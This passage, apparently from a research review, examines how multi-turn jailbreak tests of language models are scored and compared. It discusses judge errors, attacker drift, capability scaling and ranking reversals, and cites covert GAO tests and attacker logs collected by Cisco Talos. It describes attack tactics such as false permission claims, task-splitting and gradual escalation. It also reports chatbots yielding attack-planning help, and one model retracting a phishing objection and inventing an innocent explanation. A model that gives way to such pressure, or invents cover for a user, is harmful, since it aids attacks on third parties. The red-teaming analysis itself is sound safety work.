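The errors also vary between target models. Song and colleagues found that two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B for the same multi-turn attacks. They also found that Llama Guard, which belongs to the same family as the only classifier Salmani and Lewis used, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The ranking of target models can depend less on the judge than the success rates do. In *MJ* (2026), the ranking stayed largely the same across three judges.

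Some disagreements between judges don't change the number of jailbreaks counted. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot at Montclair State University, pairs of judges gave a reply the same score on a five-point scale only 41 to 60% of the time, mostly because they disagreed over whether a refusal was firm or soft. But all three judges agreed on the four jailbreaks in the 15 conversations, a rate of 26.7%. The small sample is a bigger problem, because four successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%.

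### The last reply or any reply

The tester has to decide which of the ten replies in a ten-turn conversation count. Under *any-reply scoring*, an attack succeeds if the judge accepts at least one reply within the turn limit. *SoK* defines success this way. Under *last-reply scoring*, only the final reply counts. An attacker who gets the forbidden help on the fourth turn and a refusal on the tenth succeeds only under any-reply scoring.

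In tests by Feng and colleagues, an attack called GOAT achieved an average of 17.6% of HarmBench goals when only the last reply counted, and 63.0% when any of the first ten replies could count.

They favor last-reply scoring mainly because any-reply scoring gives a long attack extra chances to succeed, and also because they think an attacker should know when it has succeeded. They acknowledge that a model can't take back what it has already told the user, so they report both figures. Any-reply scoring seems the better choice for testing a model, because last-reply scoring gives the model credit when an attacker fails to stop in time, even though the user already has the harmful answer.

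Like repeated attempts, any-reply scoring gives the judge more chances to flag a reply wrongly, so a person should check the flagged replies.

The choice of rule makes no difference if an attack stops as soon as its judge accepts a reply and the same judge gives the final score, because the accepted reply is also the last one. Two papers that both score the last reply may therefore be measuring different things if one attack stops on success and the other always runs to the end. Testers can avoid this problem by saving a verdict for every reply, which lets readers calculate either figure.

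### Attackers that refuse or lose their way

An attacker model can fail in ways that make the target look safer than it is. According to Owiredu-Ashley, ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write adversarial messages because of their own safety training, so the pilot used an attacker specially trained for the task. Even that attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each refusal used up one of the ten rounds. Gemini's one jailbreak in five conversations is therefore not directly comparable with Claude's two in five, and both samples are very small.

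*Attacker drift*, in which the attacker gradually stops pursuing its goal, is harder to notice. After it appeared in the pilot's longer trial runs, Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to pursue its goal on every turn. This made drift less common but didn't eliminate it. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports a similar problem in failed attacks, where the target's refusals and warnings steered the attacker towards harmless questions.

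If the attacker drifts from its goal after 15 turns, only the first 15 turns of a 30-turn test in effect test the target. The target will pass the later turns easily and will seem to become safer as the conversation gets longer. A tester can look for drift by grading the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies. This is easier when the attacker makes open demands than when it uses a gradual strategy such as Crescendo, in which a harmless-looking message may still serve the harmful goal.

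Drift also makes the turn limit a poor measure of difficulty. Two attacker models with the same limit may spend very different numbers of turns on the goal. Replacing the attacker with one that stays on task makes the test harder even though the limit hasn't changed.

### When the target becomes more capable than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how attack success depends on the abilities of the attacker and target models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using four attack methods and up to 25 tries per request. To keep refusals by the attackers from distorting the results, they first removed the attackers' safety training. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

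More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target's exam score exceeded the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + c, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(A) - \operatorname{logit}(T)$$

where *A* and *T* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The typical values across their targets were *k* = 1.73 and *c* = −0.79. For an attacker with an exam score of 62%, about that of the strongest one in the study, the formula predicts the following.

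| Target's exam score | Predicted share of goals reached |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

A test with this attacker would go from informative to almost useless as the targets improved, even if the requests, the budget and the judge stayed the same.

The formula has the same shape as the two-parameter model from item response theory. Rearranged, it gives the chance that the target stays safe as

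$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(1.73\,(\operatorname{logit}(T) - \operatorname{logit}(A) + 0.46)\big)$$

The target's capability takes the place of θ, and the attacker's capability sets the item's difficulty. A fixed attacker therefore keeps the difficulty fixed, and its success rate should fall as targets get better at resisting it. Eventually, though, nearly every target passes.

Replacing the attacker each year with the strongest model available would keep the test informative, but success rates from different years would no longer be comparable. If the attacker and the target both gained one unit on the log-odds scale, the success rate would stay the same, and the target would seem not to have improved. It would be better to keep the old attacker for comparison, add a stronger one, and run both on some of the same targets to measure how much harder the new one makes the test. The old attacker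 should be a model the tester has a copy of, since a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

But exam scores are a rough guide to safety. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, while later Llama models followed the general trend. The curve is also based on the assumption that attackers use their general abilities. Nearly all the exam scores correlated with attackers' success, but social science scores predicted it better than science and engineering scores, which suggests that persuasion plays a part.

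Specialised training can compensate for a lack of general ability. Feng and colleagues trained a small attacker separately against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it achieved between 53.5% and 80.5% of HarmBench goals. When trained only against the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved between 2.5% and 10.1% against the same three models. Using "a seven-billion-parameter attacker" in every test therefore does little to keep the attacker's strength constant, because strength also depends on the exact version and what it trained against. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trains an attacker through repeated contests with its targets. This is useful for finding new weaknesses, but the attacker's strength can change along with the targets' strength.

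A better judge inside the attack can't make up for a weak attacker. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and changed the judge that ranked their messages. Better judges picked better messages, which raised the success rate when only the top-ranked message counted, but the rate barely changed when all 25 messages counted. The judge that gives the final verdict has a different role from the one that guides the attack, and it can still change the published result, as the 69-point drop for Foot-in-the-Door shows.

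The strength of a method can also depend on the model that runs it. Crescendo did worse overall than two single-turn attacks when Panfilov and colleagues gave all three the same number of queries. They attribute its original success to its attacker model, GPT-4, which was highly capable for its time. A description of a test therefore needs to include the attacker model as well as the method and number of turns.

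Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective in the same way, and represent them with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. This is the weakest part of the forecast. People learn from earlier attempts and apply what they discover to other requests, as the researchers point out, so a constant score may underestimate them.

### When can two success rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out two conditions that together are enough to make comparing two rates valid. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. The paper, by researchers at Microsoft, likens an invalid comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another, which extra data would not make fair.

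A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The first attack could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second got only one. A request that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figures therefore don't show that the first attack is better.

Another study had compared plain requests, tried once each, with 17 jailbreak methods that each got about 50 tries per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. The Microsoft researchers sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies turned up, and reached 83%. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from the number of tries, and the remaining five points mean little because the researchers used a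 slightly different judge.

The requests may also be a poor measure of safety. Of the ten requests in that study's "political activities" category, the researchers thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers such requests can have a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

Equal conditions still aren't enough if the judge makes different errors on different models. The researchers give an example with two models that both fail exactly half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The test reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures follow if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second model the shares are 90% and 30%. A tester who knows the error rates can undo the bias by rearranging the earlier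 formula:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both models. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of each model's replies, including some that the judge rejected. The formula applies to single replies, so a test that counts a success if any of many attempts works needs a more complex correction.

Using the same judge for several years isn't enough to keep a test setting fixed, because new models write differently and the judge may make more mistakes on them than on the models it was first checked against. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method. A tester who has to replace the judge can regrade old results from saved replies. Regrading corrects the final verdicts, but it doesn't change how the old judge helped to steer or stop conversations.

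Some developers already publish most of the information a reader needs. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, a 2026 technical report on two models, lists its attacker (DeepSeek-V3.2), judge (GPT-OSS 120B) and budget (20 turns) together. The report also warns that the resulting scores are the share of attacks that failed, so higher is better, while another of its tables uses the opposite convention.

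## Do harder tests put models in the same order?

The model that ranks safest when users ask plainly doesn't always rank safest when they push back, disguise the request or continue the conversation. Some of the published changes in ranking are probably real. Others may arise because the easy and hard tests used different requests or measured different things, or because the models' scores were barely distinguishable to begin with.

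Suppose model A complies with 2% of plain requests and model B with 10%. If a harder version of the test affects both equally, the log-odds of compliance rise by the same amount for each. A rise of 2.5 takes A to 20% and B to 58%. The scores look much worse and the gap between them grows from 8 points to 38, but A is still safer. If the harder version instead exploits a weakness that only A has, A might rise to 60% and B to 15%, and the order reverses. For each model *m*, the useful quantity is the shift

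$$\Delta_m = \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{hard}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{easy}})$$

If all models shift by about the same amount, the order holds except between models that were nearly level at the start.

Chance can also change the order. If two runs of the easy test produce rankings that correlate at 0.9, and two runs of the hard test produce rankings that correlate at 0.7, the easy and hard rankings would correlate at only about √(0.9 × 0.7), or 0.79, even if both tests measured exactly the same thing.

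### Cisco's 15 closed models

The largest comparison across companies is a study Cisco published in May 2026. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting one Grok model twice because Cisco tested it with reasoning on and off. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. In the multi-turn test, an attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The 15 models together faced 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations in that test. Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions a finished product might add.

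Single-turn attack success rates (ASR) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows nine of the models. The other six had multi-turn ASR between 12% and 17%.

| Model | Single-turn ASR (share of prompts) | Multi-turn ASR (share of attacks) | Change in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | +2.7 |
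| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | +2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | +0.9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | −1.4 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | +1.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | −1.8 |

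Cisco concludes that single-turn results do not reliably predict multi-turn results. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, for example, ranked twelfth of 15 on single prompts and first in conversations. Across the nine models in the table, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.40. Without the three Amazon models, the correlation is 0.89, so most of the disagreement comes from those three.

Some of the other changes also look less dramatic in log-odds. Gemini 3 Pro rose by 55 points and GPT-5.4 by 22, but both shifted by 2.5 in log-odds, because Gemini started from a rate where the same shift produces a larger change in points. Cisco recommends manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would cover eight of the 15 models. This rule excludes Claude Opus 4.5, whose ASR rose fivefold, but includes Grok with reasoning on, whose log-odds shifted about half as much as Claude's.

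### How a multi-turn score can be lower

The multi-turn figure for Amazon's models is probably lower than the single-turn figure because the two columns measure different things. The single-turn figure counts prompts, while the multi-turn figure counts attacks, of which there were about 4.8 per conversation. It would be strange if an attacker with more turns got less out of the models. The choice of unit matters here as much as the choice between counting goals and counting attempts.

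If all conversations contained the same number of attacks, Nova Lite's 28.87% could mean that between 29% and 100% of its conversations failed. For Nova 2 Lite, the range is about 8% to 38%, which includes its single-turn rate of 34%. The apparent improvement could therefore disappear if Cisco counted conversations.

The two tests also used different requests. Cisco built the single-turn set partly from prompts already known to succeed often, and many of them use manipulation, such as impersonation or paraphrase, so the comparison is between two kinds of attack rather than between plain requests and hard ones. In the single-turn test, attacks succeeded most often for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In the multi-turn test, among categories with at least 50 attacks, they succeeded most often for murder (61.33%) and least often for bomb threats (3.70%). A model that readily produces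 profanity but refuses to discuss murder would do badly on the first test and well on the second, whatever the number of turns.

Each model was tested in only about 97 conversations, with about 466 attacks in total. For a model with an attack success rate of 13%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the attacks are independent, and about seven if attacks in the same conversation always succeed or fail together. Seven of the models scored between 11.16% and 16.20%, so their order is unreliable. Gemini's rise is far too large to be due to chance.

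Cisco also took the success labels from its existing testing process without rechecking them, and doesn't report how often its judges agreed. The company has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and says the findings are meant to inform Cisco AI Defense, a product it sells. This makes outside replication more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the figures.

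### Does each strategy produce its own ranking?

The multi-turn attacks used five main strategies, and their average success rates were fairly close, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, however, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. Because of these gaps, Cisco advises publishing results for each strategy separately.

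These gaps don't show that the order of the models depends on the strategy, though separate results for each strategy would be useful. The gap between the best and worst models over all strategies together was 80.41 points. Gaps of roughly that size would appear within each strategy even if the models came in the same order under all five. Grok with reasoning off was in fact highly vulnerable to all five. The correlations between the five rankings would be better evidence than the gaps.

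### Broken ties and real reversals

Some changes in order happen because the easier test didn't produce an order at all. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. It then ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model, in which the attacker split the harmful goal into smaller requests.

| Model | ASR, single-turn jailbreaks | ASR, four-turn conversations |
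|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |

Four models refused every single-turn jailbreak, but their scores in the four-turn test were spread over 70 points. For OLMo, Gemma and Qwen, the harder test only separated models that had tied. DeepSeek-R1's ranking reversed, from joint safest to least safe, and with 1,000 conversations per model, the gap between it and Granite is too large to be chance. Pratap and colleagues warn against comparing the single-turn and four-turn results directly, because the attacks differ. The four-turn test also ran with a monitor designed to stop harmful conversations.

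Granite and Phi-4 remained the two models most vulnerable to single-turn jailbreaks with each of the added defences, which filter or alter the user's message. Adding these defences changed the order of the models much less than switching to a different kind of attack did.

The best evidence from outside the industry is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Fudan University. The team compared five models on standard text benchmarks and then under 30 jailbreak methods, applied to a separate set of 100 harmful requests. The figures are the share of safe replies, so higher is better.

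| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.2 stayed first, but Grok moved from last to second and Doubao from third to last. (The report's summary calls Grok last or nearly last on every dimension, which its own jailbreak results contradict.)

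The choice of benchmarks might explain this, because the first column includes a multiple-choice test of social bias. Ma and colleagues also used a Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the five benchmarks, which may have put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage. But they didn't filter the other two, which test refusal, and on those alone Qwen3-VL ties with GPT-5.2 for first place while Grok is still last. The order then changes even more under jailbreaks, with Qwen3-VL falling from joint first to fourth.

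The judge also seems to have mislabeled some replies. Under jailbreaks, it classed 80.8% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have classed more than a quarter of the replies as unsafe refusals. A model can refuse and then give harmful help anyway, but probably not that often. The order of the models was the same by either label, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

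Ma and colleagues also counted the requests on which a model withstood all 30 methods. No model did so on more than 6% of requests, and two never did. Results this low mean the test is too hard to rank the models.

On requests that combined images and text, all five models ranked in the same order on the standard and adversarial tests. The same group of models can therefore keep its order on one pair of tests but not on another. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the adversarial test (97.2%) than on the standard one (92.1%), so a test labeled adversarial isn't necessarily harder.

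Three models appear in both this study and Cisco's. In both, GPT-5.2 did best and Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of Grok on the first test. On the second, Grok overtook Gemini in Ma and colleagues' results. In Cisco's, Grok overtook Gemini with reasoning on but stayed behind with reasoning off. The two teams, which used different requests and judges, may therefore have found the same reversal, but only if Ma and colleagues ran Grok with reasoning on.

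When a study keeps the goals the same, the order of the models sometimes holds. The four AI companions in Liao and colleagues' table ranked the same at seven turns as at one. But the order can also change. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally safe when given only the final message, but far apart when four earlier turns came before it. So differences in requests and units can't explain every change in order.

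### Reasoning mode

In Cisco's test, Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) 44.83 points lower when it was set to reason before replying than when it wasn't. Its single-turn ASR was only 10.17 points lower. On the log-odds scale, the reductions are 2.3 and 0.5, so the higher starting rate in conversations doesn't fully explain the larger drop. The multi-turn difference is also larger than the 36-point gap between Grok with reasoning on and the safest model in the study. A ranking that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" therefore leaves out whether reasoning was on, which readers need to know.

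Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found a similar difference between two models from the Chinese company Moonshot. TEMPEST is an automated attack that pursues a harmful goal through several branches of a conversation at once and drops the less promising ones. Young used 100 goals from JailbreakBench and allowed up to six branches per goal, with up to five turns in each. The attack succeeded on 97% of the goals against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking.

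Some of the difference may come from training, because Moonshot released K2 Thinking as a separate model that it had trained further. Young nevertheless treats this as a controlled comparison of one model with and without reasoning. The Grok comparison is better controlled, because Cisco changed only a setting.

Reasoning may help because the model can notice where a conversation is heading before it answers. It can also create new weaknesses. Young's review of earlier work includes H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's visible reasoning and reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. Another study in the review found that models became safer when their reasoning was turned off. DeepSeek-R1, which went from joint safest to least safe in Pratap and colleagues' test, is a reasoning model. The benefit probably depends on the attack and on whether the developer trained the model to reason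 about safety.

### Do safety scores just track general capability?

A safety score can improve because a model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argued that developers could then present ordinary progress as progress in safety. To find out which tests allow this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on a range of capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised the scores and found the single weighted combination that varied most between models, which explained about 71% of the variance. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score:

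$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

where *B* is the table of standardised benchmark results, with a row for each model *i*, and *PC*₁ holds the weights. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (how well replies match people's preferences) | 0.79 |
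| ANLI (misleading questions about text) | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with altered wording) | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP (jailbreaks written by an attacker model) | −0.43 |
| GCG (jailbreaks found by computer search) | −0.28 |

Older robustness tests such as ANLI largely measured capability, but on jailbreaks, more capable models did slightly worse, if anything. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be unlikely to occur by chance. Only the correlation for TAP exceeds that threshold, and only slightly.

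Cisco cites Ren and colleagues as evidence that single-turn attack success rates follow capability rather than real progress in safety, but their jailbreak results don't support that. All three sets of jailbreaks came from HarmBench, where every attack ends in one message and one reply, and more capable models didn't tend to do better on any of them. Ren and colleagues do contrast static tests with dynamic attacks, but the static tests are older robustness tests and the dynamic attacks are jailbreaks and similar attacks, so the contrast isn't between single-turn and multi-turn tests.

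A correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test fails to measure safety. More capable models may be better at recognising what a user intends, and companies that spend more on capability may spend more on safety training. A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a test that measured nothing would have one too. They recommend reporting the correlation for new safety benchmarks. Reporting it for each difficulty level within a test would be just as informative.

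Young's replication covers ten models from eight companies, with between 12 billion and one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Young concludes that size doesn't predict robustness. The correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.12, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, and one of the largest, Mistral Large 3, both failed on all 100 goals.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With only ten models, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 or more to be distinguishable from chance. Six of the ten had attack success rates between 96% and 100%, so the test could hardly separate them, whatever their size. Size is also only a rough measure of capability, because most of these models use a small fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek V3.1 served as the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. On a sample of 500 conversations,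 its verdicts matched those of Llama Guard 3, an independent safety classifier, 78.8% of the time, and it flagged more replies as harmful.

The number of replies the attacker needed separates the six weakest models better than the attack success rate (ASR) does. Mistral Large 3 gave 115 replies over the whole test, barely more than one per goal, and Cogito 2.1 gave 3,318, although their ASRs were 100% and 96%. But the reply count can't simply replace the ASR as a ranking. Kimi K2 Thinking, the most resistant model, gave only 2,804 replies under Young's attack, fewer than Cogito 2.1, presumably because the program kept abandoning conversations that weren't making progress.

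Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks tend to fail once a model becomes more capable than its attacker, so adaptive tests can bring back the link between capability and test results. But a more capable model isn't always harder to attack. In Cisco's test, multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4, about twice as often as against its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%).

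In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, capability and robustness improved together. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreaks and against attackers that adapt over several turns, both without production filters. Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had widely released at the time, did better than the earlier models in both tests. The fixed set favours Astra because attacker models wrote its prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. The result against adaptive attackers is more convincing because OpenAI had kept those attackers out of Astra's training.

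OpenAI attributes the improvement to new robustness training rather than to greater capability. A comparison within one family of models can't separate their effects, because both changed between versions. It also can't show how Astra's successor would rank against Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 as the attacks get harder. That would take an outside test that gives all three models the same goals in both conditions.

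## Do harder tests reflect what real users do?

Like the simulated users in harder tests, people who misuse chatbots insist, make false claims and split up their requests. But most users give up sooner than a simulated attacker, and they use finished products with filters and account checks that many tests leave out. A model that complies with 30% of the requests in a hard test may therefore comply far less often in ordinary use, though it may comply far more often with someone determined enough.

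### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots at the time, without telling the companies that make them (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

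Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got round these safeguards with what it calls common techniques. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the tests, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots, then improvised follow-ups based on the replies, which worked. In laboratory tests, models also resist familiar jailbreaks much better than they resist a user who adapts.

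Whether a test grades single replies or the whole exercise also makes a large difference here. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. GAO counted the whole exercise as one success. The two also applied different standards, since a reply can stay within OpenAI's policy and still contribute to a plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a similar count from one of the companies, which classed about a third of more than 300 exchanges as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. A test that graded such replies one at a time would have given the chatbot an excellent score.

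These counts also suggest how much effort a real attacker might make. Three hundred messages would fill 30 ten-turn conversations, and GAO was prepared to spend 24 working hours on each chatbot. Most multi-turn tests allow the attacker much less effort.

The tests show that a persistent user could get this help in spring 2026, but not how often attempts would succeed, because GAO ran only one test per chatbot. Even if we treat the four tests as repeated trials of the same thing, four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. GAO didn't disclose its prompts or which chatbot received which scenario, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or rank the chatbots. All four companies say their products have improved since. The investigators were also professionals with a reason to continue after the first refusal, and a real novice might have stopped there.

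### What attackers' logs contain

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied real attackers in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. It collected logs of prompts that criminals and other hackers had left on computers where they used AI tools.

Talos found that attackers most often claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied without proof. Others described their work as a security competition, split a project across several sessions so that each part looked harmless, or used neutral words for what they were doing. Talos found no elaborate disguises or ciphers. Mild pressure, task-splitting and slight rewording of this kind are easy to include in a test.

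One user was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model objected once the real targets became clear, and kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic tool. A test that graded only the last reply would have counted this as a pass. In another case, a model told a bulk emailer that the plan was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. When the emailer claimed that the addresses came from the site's own former users, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

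This seems to conflict with *PsychJail*, in which techniques close to plain pressure seldom worked. The requests may explain the difference. Testing your own network is legitimate but testing a stranger's is a crime, so a user's claim to own the network affects whether the model should help. No claim of permission would make it right to explain how to build a bomb. Tests that use only requests like the bomb example will understate how well a simple lie can work when the right answer depends on facts the model can't check.

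The logs don't show how often any of this works. Talos gives no count of accepted and refused requests, and it chose its cases to illustrate a range of activity. It could only study people who were careless enough to leave logs, and people whose requests a model refused immediately probably left fewer of them.

### Long conversations without an attacker

Some of the best support for longer tests comes from users who aren't trying to get around a model's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that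 goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI's statement confirms that the decline seen in laboratory tests also occurs in a deployed product, but OpenAI didn't report how large the decline is or how many turns it takes. The statement also doesn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of changes in the user. Someone who writes hundreds of messages in a crisis may be in a worse state by the end, and may be harder to answer well.

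OpenAI's later figures suggest considerable progress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65 to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI considered the model over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. Like OpenAI's other deliberately hard tests, these conversations don't represent average traffic.

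Nine months after its first statement on the problem, OpenAI announced updates to ChatGPT for cases in which risk emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many failures remain.

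An insistent attacker represents distressed users poorly. In *CompanionSafe*, for example, the simulated user tried to draw out harmful behaviour. A distressed person may never ask for anything forbidden. The main question is then whether the model detected that something was wrong, and counting refusals would not answer it.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated users using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said, then had a language model play the user and write the next message. Huang compared that message with the one the person had written. Users counted as pushing back if they doubted or rejected the reply, or insisted on their original position.

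| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

All but one of the simulators pushed back more than people did. The Claude models covered only 200 of the conversations. The table also leaves out anyone who stopped writing, which real users did more often after a challenge but simulators rarely did. The challenges were unusually clear, too. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8 to 10% of real users pushed back.

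In a five-turn conversation where the model refuses every time, the user has to push back four times in a row. If each refusal had a 20.5% chance of provoking another attempt, independently of the others, about one conversation in 570 would reach the fifth turn. The true share is probably higher, because someone who has insisted once is more likely to insist again. But a simulated attacker instructed never to give up always reaches the fifth turn, so the compliance rate it produces describes a rare kind of conversation. That rate is suitable for estimating what a determined person could achieve, but misleading as an estimate for users in general.

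Simulated users can also push too little at the wrong moment. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it disputed 49% of the challenges that a judge model considered incorrect but only 21% of the correct ones, while real users disputed both at similar rates (24% and 19%). A simulated user like this would accept a justified refusal more readily than a mistaken one, unless its instructions told it to persist. Huang's data are only a rough guide to safety tests because they concern disagreements over what a user had said, not refusals of harmful requests, and language models did all the labelling.

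Simulated users are also more polite than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29% of people's messages to a customer service agent were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and that people were more accusatory. The AI agents succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote about as many messages as people but used polite expressions in 39.2% of them, compared with 19.9% for people. A pressure test that relies on such a simulator may apply more persistent but less unpleasant pressure than real users do.

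### The model and the product around it

Companies put other protections around the models they deploy. OpenAI described several in 2025, including classifiers that block unsafe replies and human reviewers who can ban a user planning to harm others. Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models left such protections out, as many tests do.

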